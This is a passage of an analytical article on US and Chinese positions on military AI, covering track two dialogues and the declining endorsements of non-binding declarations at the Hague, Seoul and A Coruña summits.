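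Records of track two talks are weak evidence of what governments will do. Participants tend to favour dialogue already. Chinese participants can rarely stray far from official policy, and American ones may be out of favour with the administration in office. A former official also gives up nothing by conceding that both countries' military AI is dangerous. Still, if Chinese and American specialists can't agree in private on what a term means, their governments are unlikely to agree on one during an emergency.

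### The military AI summits

Support from the United States and China for public commitments on military AI has declined since 2023. Both countries endorsed a general call to action that year at the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, only the United States of the two endorsed the blueprint. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country signed.

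Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña supported the final declaration, which set out 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the signatories. The non-binding principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They also called on governments to share information about their oversight, but only where national security allowed. Some delegates thought strained relations between the United States and Europe had made other countries hesitate.

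The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be more limited than their adversaries. If it were strictly a prisoner's dilemma, kinder language would not help. But the principles required so little that signing would hardly have put anyone at a disadvantage. It seems more likely that the United States refused because it dislikes international rules. China has often said that it prefers to make such rules at the United Nations. That may be sincere, but it had endorsed the text in The Hague.

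Unusually, the American and Chinese governments both declined to sign the declaration at A Coruña on the same day. An observer who takes the Chinese refusal as a sign of aggressive plans has to explain why the American one is different. Chinese officials have the same problem, because five weeks later the defence spokesman Jiang Bin criticised American military AI and insisted that humans must stay in charge, although his government had declined to sign a declaration that said so.
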